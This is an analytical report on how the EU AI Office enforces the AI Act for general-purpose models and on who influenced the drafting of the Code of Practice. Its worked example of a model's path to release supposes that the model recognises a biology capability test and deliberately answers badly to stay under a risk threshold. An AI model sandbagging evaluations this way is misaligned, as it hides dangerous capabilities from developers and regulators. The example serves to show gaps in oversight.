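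Article 93 lets the Commission request that providers take steps to comply with some of their duties, but it leaves out those in Article 55, which include testing models and reducing risks. If a provider tested its model carelessly, the Commission could fine it, test the model itself or, if necessary and appropriate, restrict the model. But Article 93 gives it no express power to request that the provider redo the tests properly. A provider might still offer something similar during a "structured dialogue", the formal discussion that the AI Office can hold before it requests a measure. The Commission can make a provider's commitments to reduce a systemic risk binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

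The Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that a provider has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission can block a release even though no official has to approve one. To do this in time, it would need to know about the danger beforehand, and in most cases the provider would have to tell it.

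### The fine for refusing to cooperate

All of these powers depend on companies not finding it cheaper to refuse. Lawfare puts the maximum fine for ignoring an information request or denying access to a model at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, a third of the general maximum in percentage terms. The law itself is stricter. The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the version of 27 July 2026, has no lower tier. The general maximum of 3 percent or €15 million applies whenever a provider intentionally or negligently

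- breaches the relevant provisions of the Act,
- fails to comply with an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information,
- fails to comply with a measure under Article 93, or
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Lawfare may have confused this with another article of the Act. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the maximum fine of 1 percent or €7.5 million under Article 99(5), which covers misleading information that companies give to notified bodies and national authorities.

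For the hypothetical provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for refusing to hand over a document is €600 million; under Lawfare's figure, it would be €200 million. That lower maximum would let a provider whose documents proved a serious breach save up to €400 million by withholding them. Because the maximum is actually the same for refusal and breach, the provider can't count on that saving, although the Commission could still fine it less for refusing than for the breach.

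It is unclear whether the wording on misleading information covers Model Reports. The wording comes directly after the reference to Article 91 requests, so it most naturally covers answers to those requests, but companies send Model Reports without being asked. If a report were misleading, the Commission might have to rely on the general ground of breaching the Act instead. It could avoid the problem by formally requesting the same information. The Future of Life Institute argues that the general ground is probably wide enough to cover procedural duties too, such as notifying the Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold.

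In these proceedings, providers get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a general limit of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider misled it.

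### What a company gains by signing

In its guidelines for providers, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and tells them they will benefit from "increased trust". According to Lawfare, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

The Future of Life Institute worries about the extra trust given to signatories, and thinks it makes complaints from national authorities, other companies and the scientific panel more important. But fewer requests to signatories don't necessarily leave the AI Office knowing less, because signatories send in their frameworks and Model Reports without being asked. A company outside the Code can wait for a request before providing much of the same material. The bigger danger is that the Office will pay more attention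 to whether a signatory's report is complete than to whether it is true.

Signing the Code doesn't give a provider a presumption of conformity, which would treat it as complying with the law unless someone showed otherwise. Article 53 gives that presumption only to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, which the EU's official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider can rely on a code only until such a standard exists. In the Code's objectives, Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that adherence isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance".

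### The complaint about energy figures

A signatory could follow the Code and still break the Act if the two differ. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, believes they already do. The Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, but he argued in a July 2025 letter to the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, that the Code lets companies avoid disclosing it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). He wanted the Commission to fix this when it assessed whether the Code was adequate.

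The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Lagodinsky alleged the exemption for missing energy data violates the Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable.

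The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy and explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity across the EU, as Lagodinsky had suggested, and requested a meeting by 20 March. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* later listed the inquiry as ongoing. The Omnibus has since abolished the option of general validity, so that part of her request matters less.

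The Ombudswoman has asked for explanations and hasn't found that the Code contradicts the Act. If it does, the Act prevails, and the Commission could request the missing energy figures under Article 91. That would work only if the provider had measured its energy use or could reconstruct it. The Commission is also working on how to measure the energy use of AI models, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes. This work could eventually make it harder for providers to justify not having the data.

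### One model from first test to release

Suppose a signatory is training its first model with systemic risk and plans to release it on Monday 1 March 2027. The table shows where the main facts about the model come from.

| Step | Who produces the fact | Who sees it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test during training | The company's staff | The company, and the AI Office if it asks | The AI Office, from the company's records |
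| Crossing the compute threshold | The company, from its own count | The Commission, within two weeks | The AI Office, by requesting records |
| Setting the risk tiers | The company | The AI Office, in the framework | The AI Office, by disputing the reasoning |
| Full tests before release | The company and, unless an exception applies, an external evaluator | The company, and the evaluator for its own tests | The evaluator before release, the AI Office later |
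| Decision to release | The company's management | The AI Office, in the Model Report | The AI Office, usually after release |
| Behaviour after release | The company, users and researchers | The company sees most of it | External evaluators and the AI Office |

In December, an early version of the model solves 31 percent of 400 problems about planning biological experiments. On 4 January, the company notifies the Commission that the model will cross the compute threshold. The company then has four weeks to approve its safety framework. It sets the start of its dangerous tier at 40 percent and, with a safety margin of 5 points, will add safeguards if a model reaches 35 percent. The company already knew the December result when it chose these numbers, and the Code doesn't forbid this. The AI Office receives the framework by 8 February and can question the tier, but has no official figure to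 compare it with.

The full tests run from 25 January to 19 February. The final model solves 136 of the 400 problems, or 34 percent, so the company decides the risk is acceptable. Its staff haven't noticed that in eight of the failed attempts the model recognised the test and deliberately gave a bad answer. If it had solved those eight, it would have scored 36 percent and crossed the company's own risk threshold. An external evaluator with different problems might have discovered this, but no qualified applicants answered the company's public call for one.

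The model goes on sale on 1 March, and the AI Office gets an interim report with the justification for release. The full Model Report, with the test results, arrives on 22 March. It contains five random samples from the biology test, which the company drew itself. These have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of the eight suspicious attempts. If the Office asks for 100 samples instead, as the Code allows, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The Office can then request the remaining records under Article 91 and, if those are inconclusive, test the model itself under Article 92, but by then customers will have been using the model for more than three weeks.

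## Who was heard while the Code was drafted

The Code allows the company in that example to set its own risk tier, draw its own samples and go ahead without an outside tester. Thirteen people wrote those provisions between September 2024 and July 2025, while companies, campaigners, lawmakers and the US government pressed for changes. Official documents and participants' accounts show fairly well who had the chance to speak to the thirteen, but they show much less clearly whose arguments worked.

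### The thirteen chairs

Under the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), academics and other independent experts could volunteer to lead the drafting. The AI Office chose among them based on expertise, ability to do the job and independence. According to the European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independence included having no financial interests, and the Office also wanted a mix of genders and home countries. According to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*, three members of the European Parliament had already questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise.

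The Commission presented its choices on 30 September 2024, the day the drafting began.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
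| 4. Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Nine of the thirteen worked or studied at universities. None of the biographies in the Commission's announcement, which IEU Monitoring reposted, mentions a current job with a model provider, although Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Drafters can have strong views about a text without having a financial interest in it. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped build the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Privitera was the lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel. Drafters with this background might well have put biological weapons and loss of human control at the top of their list of risks without any lobbying.

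Some critics of the Code thought the choice of chairs put industry at a disadvantage. A lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warns of overly prescriptive rules. The description exaggerates, because most of the chairs were academics, though a few ran or worked for non-profits.

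### Who could change the text

The chairs' main task was to turn participants' comments into successive drafts. The AI Office wanted the final text to reflect the submissions as far as possible while implementing the Act convincingly. The chairs therefore didn't have to follow the majority, and could reject a popular request if they thought it conflicted with the Act.

The AI Office decided who was eligible to take part, oversaw the process and supplied the proposal from which the second working group was to develop its list of systemic risks. Some of the wording of that list, which became one of the most disputed parts of the Code, may therefore come from officials rather than from the chairs or the companies.

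Once the chairs had finished, the AI Office and the AI Board would judge whether the Code was adequate. If it wasn't, the Commission could write common rules itself. In the dispute over energy figures, the Commission maintained that it couldn't amend the text. The Ombudswoman closed her inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

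Because the Commission can reject the whole text, it also has some influence over the parts. Chairs who have spent months on a draft will want to know in advance what officials would refuse, and these chairs worked with the AI Office throughout.

### Written comments and up-voted questions

The plenary, the assembly of everyone who took part, was fairly easy to join. Organisations with a relevant interest could apply if they were in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists, and individual experts could apply too. Providers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening session, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 European Commission page on the drafting process. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both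 campaign against corporate influence on politics, puts the number of organisations at nearly 400.

Participants could join any number of the four working groups. Under the plan, each working group would meet online for each draft, and its members would then have two weeks to comment in writing. Written comments were the most equal channel, since everyone in the plenary could send them and they went to the same drafters. The AI Office received 427 submissions to its opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The thirteen drafters, most of whom had other jobs, therefore had more than 1,100 submissions to consider before the third draft.

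These totals don't show how much influence each submission had. A trade association's comments and a single academic's each count once, and a detailed legal amendment is easier to adopt than a general complaint. Large companies could also afford to draft more of these amendments. An anonymous source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the biggest technology companies have more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined.

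Participants also had little time. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, nearly a month late and without notice. Working groups met the following week, and the last summary session was on 28 March. Some participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had to apply for a slot to speak about a document before they had seen it. The European Writers' Council called the procedure rushed in a private complaint to the Commission.

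The AI Office had said in its call that participants could comment during meetings. According to the investigation, they instead submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool, and others voted for the ones they wanted answered. The Office normally took the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said there was no chat and they could react to speakers only with emojis. Other sources said the Office sometimes sidestepped controversial questions.

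Voting is a reasonable way to choose ten questions when hundreds of people are listening, but it favours groups that coordinate. If 300 people with one vote each spread their votes evenly over 30 questions, each question gets 10 votes, so another 20 people who agree in advance to support the same question would put it at the top. The investigation doesn't allege that companies did this, but it reports that Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary-general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and didn't get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

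### The provider workshops

Model providers could use all these channels and also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission announced these workshops from the start, explaining in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that providers were the main addressees of the Code and needed to be able to discuss it directly with the chairs during each drafting round. The chairs would lead the discussion and ask questions, for instance about providers' consultation responses.

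The main ways to be heard differed considerably.

| Channel | Who could use it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments on drafts | Everyone in the plenary | Survey answers |
| Plenary and working group meetings | Everyone in the plenary | Questions submitted and voted on in advance |
| Provider workshops, by March 2025 in their fourth round | Model providers | Direct discussion with the chairs |
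| Civil society workshop, held once, after the third draft | Civil society organisations | Dedicated meeting |
| AI Board and its subgroup on general-purpose models | EU governments | Briefings and meetings with the chairs |

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their criticism of the workshops on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers they obtained. They found that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of invited organisations. The list also included European providers such as Mistral AI. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops.

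Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. If so, the timing of meetings mattered more than their number, because providers could raise objections in October, before the first draft existed, when it was easy to change direction.

The promised minutes would have made up for some of this. The workshops were held under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The AI Office promised twice, in its call and again before the first workshop, to share minutes with everyone in the plenary. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had not done so by April 2025, and the Commission had not replied to the two groups' request for comment when they published. Because the minutes were to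 be "high-level", they would probably have listed topics rather than which company had asked for what. Even so, other participants could have answered arguments they learned about from the minutes.

The European Writers' Council confirmed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that two of its representatives had spoken to the investigators and supported their criticism. This makes the interviews more credible but doesn't independently corroborate the findings, since the Council was one of the sources.

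The Commission rejected the criticism. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported for Euronews in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of workshops for providers only. The Commission would have been more convincing if it had acknowledged that the channels differed and explained why.

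There is a reasonable case for giving providers a prominent role in the drafting. Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite all providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Providers have to carry out the measures, and they know things about testing large models that few outsiders do. A chair who wants to require 20 days of external testing, for example, has good reason to ask the companies what testers can do in that time. The chairs wrote in the third draft that the expertise and experience of providers continued to inform them, along with research, international approaches and the members of the working groups.

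In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported the remark, considers this reading superficial. Google was right about the numbers. If 15 companies were nearly half of the invited providers, then somewhat more than 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were providers, or about one in twelve. This would put them at a disadvantage in a vote on which questions to discuss, but it made no difference in a workshop with the chairs.

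Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, was more sympathetic to the design, though his organisation later signed a letter criticising the third draft. He told the investigators that the design could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society, which the Act didn't require, and in return gave providers direct access. The process was much more open than a negotiation between the Office and the companies alone, which the Act would apparently have allowed, but it was less transparent than the Office had promised.

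Access of this kind gave providers the chance to explain their objections to the drafters in person, repeatedly and early, without opponents in the room, but we can't tell from it whether the drafters agreed. The chairs might have listened politely and changed nothing, or used the workshops to find out which objections were bluffs. They could also have weakened a measure because a government, an academic or their own lawyers had persuaded them. To show that access had an effect, one has to find a provider's request, match it to a later change and consider who else wanted the same thing.

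Complaints about the final Code are a poor substitute for that comparison. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a technology industry association's statement issued the day the Code came out, called the Code a "disproportionate burden" on providers. Companies clearly didn't get everything they wanted. But an industry association has reason to complain even after winning most of its points, just as a campaign group has reason to call a modest concession a defeat.

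### The consultancies that handled the comments

Three organisations supported the thirteen chairs under a contract from the AI Office: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors organised contact with participants, collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. With more than 1,100 submissions, a chair may sometimes have had time to read only a summary.

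Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to model providers. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working for the AI Office. Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to CEPS's research priorities.

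The AI Office therefore seems to have applied a stricter test to the people who wrote the Code than to the firms that helped them. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, but he thought the arrangement might be politically problematic. He wanted to know whether the firms had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone didn't answer questions about conflicts, citing its clients' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS didn't respond.

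The investigation gives no example of a summary that left out an inconvenient comment or favoured a provider. Its evidence concerns the firms' incentives, which were mixed. A consultancy that sells Microsoft's products might want lighter rules for Microsoft, but it might also want to keep the Commission as a client. A consultancy that advises companies on compliance can make money from complicated rules.

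In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet reported their argument that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. The groups cited the Commission's tender conditions, which barred conflicting interests that might harm the work, and a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. The Commission hadn't answered the groups' follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

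No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. According to The Brussels Times, the Ombudswoman named three open inquiries into AI when she presented her annual report in May 2026, and none was about the consultancies. She may have declined to open an inquiry, or closed the case without much publicity. The complaint records what the groups alleged, and without a decision it adds little to the evidence they had already published.

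### Letters, a walkout and pressure from Washington

The third draft caused the biggest public dispute because it moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy from the list every provider had to assess to a list for "potential consideration". On 25 March 2025 a group of current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed on in a law. Fortune published the letter in full and reported that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had signed first.

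Benifei and other former negotiators met officials from the AI Office the same day. Benifei came away thinking that the Office had considered their points and might reverse the changes. Schaake, herself a former member of the European Parliament, praised the letter's passages on the scope of the law and said that the chairs looked forward to further discussions. Elected politicians seem to have had good access too, at least after they complained in public. They took their objections to the Commission and its officials, although the chairs were supposed to be writing the text.

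Sixteen organisations and individuals, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the European Writers' Council, then also wrote to Virkkunen. Their letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent as well as fundamental rights. On self-assessment, the signatories argued that the third draft would let the provider choose risks instead of investigating them. An external evaluator would then examine only the risks the provider had identified, and companies building on the model might get no information about the others.

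The signatories also replied to three arguments for the change.

- **It would be easier to comply.** The chairs had explained that many companies were already using a similar safety framework. The signatories answered that, of the industry frameworks the chairs cited, all but one failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material.
- **These risks arise in finished products.** On this view, the companies that build products should deal with them. The signatories replied that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties others have.
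- **Systemic risks must come from a model's most advanced capabilities.** The signatories thought this reading too narrow, because the Act also mentions a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights.

The first argument shows how industry can influence a text without lobbying. If drafters start from what companies already do, the gaps in company practice can end up in the rules. Starting there was still sensible, because the Act calls for codes to take account of existing approaches, and a framework that companies have tried is more likely to be workable. The third argument is a legal disagreement, and the chairs could have preferred the narrower reading without any company asking them to.

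The signatories acknowledged that the drafting process had "made many gains" but feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to cut the Code back so that more companies would sign. They didn't say who was applying the pressure or how they knew about it.

Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and false information from language models, left the process. Other groups considered leaving. One anonymous representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying they let officials rubber-stamp the result, but that the minimum requirements might fall even further if they left. Reporters Without Borders' departure is good evidence that it had lost confidence in the process, but weaker evidence that the chairs had ignored its comments. It also left one fewer participant to press for stronger rules on disinformation.

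The US government also applied pressure. In late April 2025 the Commission confirmed receiving a letter from the US mission to the EU objecting to the Code. According to Bloomberg, which Corporate Europe Observatory cites, the mission called the Code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. In February, President Trump had threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies, and Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris.

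Corporate Europe Observatory believes that the companies "weaponised" the US government. The companies and the government certainly wanted some of the same things, but the investigation includes no document in which a company asks for the letter. The difference between sharing aims and asking for the letter matters for any claim of capture, though in practice government and company pressure may be impossible to separate. The letter came after the third draft, so it can't explain the changes in that draft, although earlier American threats might.

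Industry could also reach the chairs through EU governments. The leaked papers by Google and Microsoft were addressed to member states, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope sent a paper to a Swedish ministry. Governments sat on the AI Board, which met the chairs during the drafting and would later judge the Code. Counts of workshop attendance do not include this lobbying.

### The months without a public draft

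Participants sent their last comments at the end of March 2025, and most of them had no draft to comment on before the final text appeared on 10 July, more than three months later. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote on 30 June 2025, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a small number of leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest draft.

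If this is right, access to the current text was a greater privilege than the workshops, because a company that has the text can propose changes to particular sentences while everyone else has to guess at the wording. That access also came when there was little chance for anyone to object before publication.

Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit that took part in the drafting debate and signed the civil society letter. Both were well placed to hear about such meetings and had a clear interest in stopping them. Their article is an opinion piece that doesn't name the companies, date the meetings or explain how they know about them. The allegation is serious, but it is weaker evidence than the workshops, which the Commission itself announced.

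Nemitz and Oueslati also explain that companies had so much leverage at this stage because some people in the EU had come to judge the Code by how many large companies would sign it. A company could therefore demand changes by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it wouldn't sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies, and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get them to sign.

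Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating the strength of its position. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, and at the time the Commission could have given even a stricter Code general validity without any signatures. But this would have meant a confrontation with the largest AI companies, and probably with the US government, weeks before the duties began to apply. Officials who wanted to avoid that had a reason to compromise even if they knew their legal position was strong.

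Most of the large American providers signed the Code. Meta is not on the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta's early announcement makes it doubtful that the company would have signed any version of the Code the drafters could have defended.

### Who discusses the Code now

The chairs' work ended with the final text, but someone still has to decide what words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" mean in practice. Since January 2026, a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office has met to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. Membership is voluntary for companies that have signed the Code, and most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The signatories include small European developers as well as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the members will sometimes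 want different things.

Civil society organisations, rightsholders and independent academics, who at least had a place in the plenary, are not members. A regulator has good reasons to explain its expectations to all the companies at once, and this is fairer than holding a series of private meetings. But the arrangement resembles the provider workshops more than the drafting process as a whole, and this time there are no independent chairs between the companies and the Office.

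The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the signatories and the AI Office discussed how to implement specific measures in the Code's Safety and Security chapter and its Copyright chapter. If the providers of the most capable models settle on a common approach in these meetings, it could count as best practice under the Code.

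## What changed between the drafts of the Code and whose requests the changes match

Comparing the versions of the Code can show whether providers' access to the chairs helped them. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first two drafts to 14 November and 19 December 2024. The third followed on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July.

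The chairs explained some of the changes themselves. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes notes after many of the commitments on the feedback the chairs received and how they responded, and several of these notes attribute feedback specifically to providers. The notes are better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a lobby paper and a later draft, because in them the chairs give their own reasons for the changes. Similar notes in Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mostly attribute the feedback to "stakeholders", which does not identify who gave it. The final Code has no such notes.

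Some of the cuts in March may come from the chairs' first careful look at a provision rather than from a concession. The chairs had warned in the second draft that they had mainly had time for clarifications and that an unchanged passage might be one they hadn't dealt with yet.

The table compares four provisions across the drafts. The last provision is split into what goes to the AI Office and what goes to the public.

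| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory systemic risk | Compulsory, but not for intentional misuse | For "potential consideration" | Provider considers whether it is systemic |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" | Due diligence, assurances and random samples | "Reasonable efforts" to ask how crawlers behaved | No specific measure |
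| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only for certain risks | Required, with exceptions | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| Report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release | By release | By release | By release, but full version can be 15 business days late |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | The same, or "similar documents" such as system cards | Where necessary to deal with systemic risk | Summaries, where necessary to deal with systemic risk |

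### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of six risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. The second draft kept it on a list of five but limited it to discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies. One example the chairs gave was a model that passes its bias on to the many products other companies build with it.

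Google and Microsoft both sent confidential papers to EU governments arguing that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk rather than a compulsory one. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers, found that they made the argument in identical wording. The third draft made the change the companies wanted, moving discrimination to "other types of risk for potential consideration". A provider had to examine a risk in this category only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

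The identical wording is good evidence that the two competitors coordinated, or at least that both copied from the same source, such as a trade association's paper. It is weaker evidence that they influenced the chairs, because the papers went to governments. Linking the papers to the draft would require evidence that a government passed the argument on or that the companies also made it to the chairs directly. Still, the match is unusually specific, since the companies named one risk and where they wanted it moved, and the next draft moved it there.

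There was also a reasonable legal argument for the change. A small, outdated model can discriminate as badly as the newest one, so discrimination is hard to describe as a risk specific to the most capable models. But companies are likely to trust a more capable model with more decisions about people. The AI Office already had doubts about the list in December, before Google and Microsoft responded to the second draft. In a note in that draft, it suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that didn't sign the Code. But in that note it didn't propose removing discrimination from the list.

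Corporate Europe Observatory also says that the second draft introduced the division between compulsory and optional risks, which gave companies a new target. This is only partly right, because the first draft already listed compulsory risks and provided that signatories "may identify" others, such as large-scale privacy infringements. The second draft was stricter about the others, because it required signatories to consider them.

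The final text reversed part of the March change. Discrimination didn't return to the compulsory list, which now has four risks, but the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues includes non-discrimination among the examples to consider when a provider works out which other risks are systemic. Brando Benifei, who had signed the lawmakers' protest letter in March, said lawmakers had secured the final text's provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The timing supports him on fundamental rights, since the lawmakers complained about the third draft and the next version was stronger. The timing supports the claim about Google and Microsoft in the same way, so it would be inconsistent to accept one inference and dismiss the other without considering it.

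Over the whole period, industry got more of what it wanted. The December draft required a provider to assess its model for large-scale discrimination, but now the provider can conclude that the risk isn't systemic and assess it no further.

### Copyright checks on third-party datasets

AI companies collect some of their training data with web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, and get the rest from other sources, including datasets assembled by others. EU law allows companies to copy works for this kind of data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder hasn't opted out. A company that obtains a finished dataset may not know whether its creators followed these rules.

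Under the first draft, signatories had to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset, but the chairs only encouraged them to ask the supplier about opt-outs. The second draft was much more demanding, which was a clear gain for rightsholders. Signatories had to seek assurances about the data's copyright status and lawful access to it, then examine whether those assurances were plausible. If they didn't get enough assurance, particularly for a public dataset, they had to make reasonable efforts to check random samples.

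Technology companies objected strongly to the copyright measures. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft wrote that these would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and "reverse the burden of proof". BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. One person at a non-profit told the investigators that companies had also resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

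In March, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in the Copyright section of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, asked signatories only to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawlers that gathered a dataset had obeyed robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. The law firms Taylor Wessing (2025) and Slaughter and May, in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, both said this narrowed the earlier duty.

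The difference would matter if a provider downloaded a collection of pirated books. The provider might have noticed the problem from a few samples under the December wording, but under the March wording it could ask whether a crawler had respected robots.txt without learning where the books came from. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, wanted the final version to extend the measures beyond web crawling.

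The final Copyright chapter has no measure on third-party datasets. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry criticised the lack of safeguards on such data. Providers still have to comply with copyright law, but the Code no longer describes how they should check data they didn't collect. Both changes to this provision after December favoured industry.

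The rest of the chapter is more mixed. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said the March version kept the core measures in "a simplified and clearer form". Rightsholders had good reason to disagree. The chairs encouraged signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy but no longer required it. The duty to avoid piracy sites now covered only those that European courts or authorities had recognised as such. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, from the Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen, warned that this would let crawlers use all the others.

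Peukert and Castets-Renard kept the prohibition on copyright-infringing uses, which signatories had to include in their terms of use, except for open-source models. They weakened a separate duty to keep a model from reproducing protected works, changing it from "best efforts" to prevent the problem to "reasonable efforts" to mitigate it. Corporate Europe Observatory overstates this cut when it reports that the prohibition itself became a promise of "reasonable efforts".

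The final text strengthened that duty again by requiring signatories to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent infringing outputs. The chairs also removed "best efforts" from the duty to respect machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt. Slaughter and May had pointed out in March that the underlying legal duty to respect opt-outs is absolute. Benifei's claim about copyright therefore has some basis too, though the chairs may have made this change only to bring the Code into line with the law.

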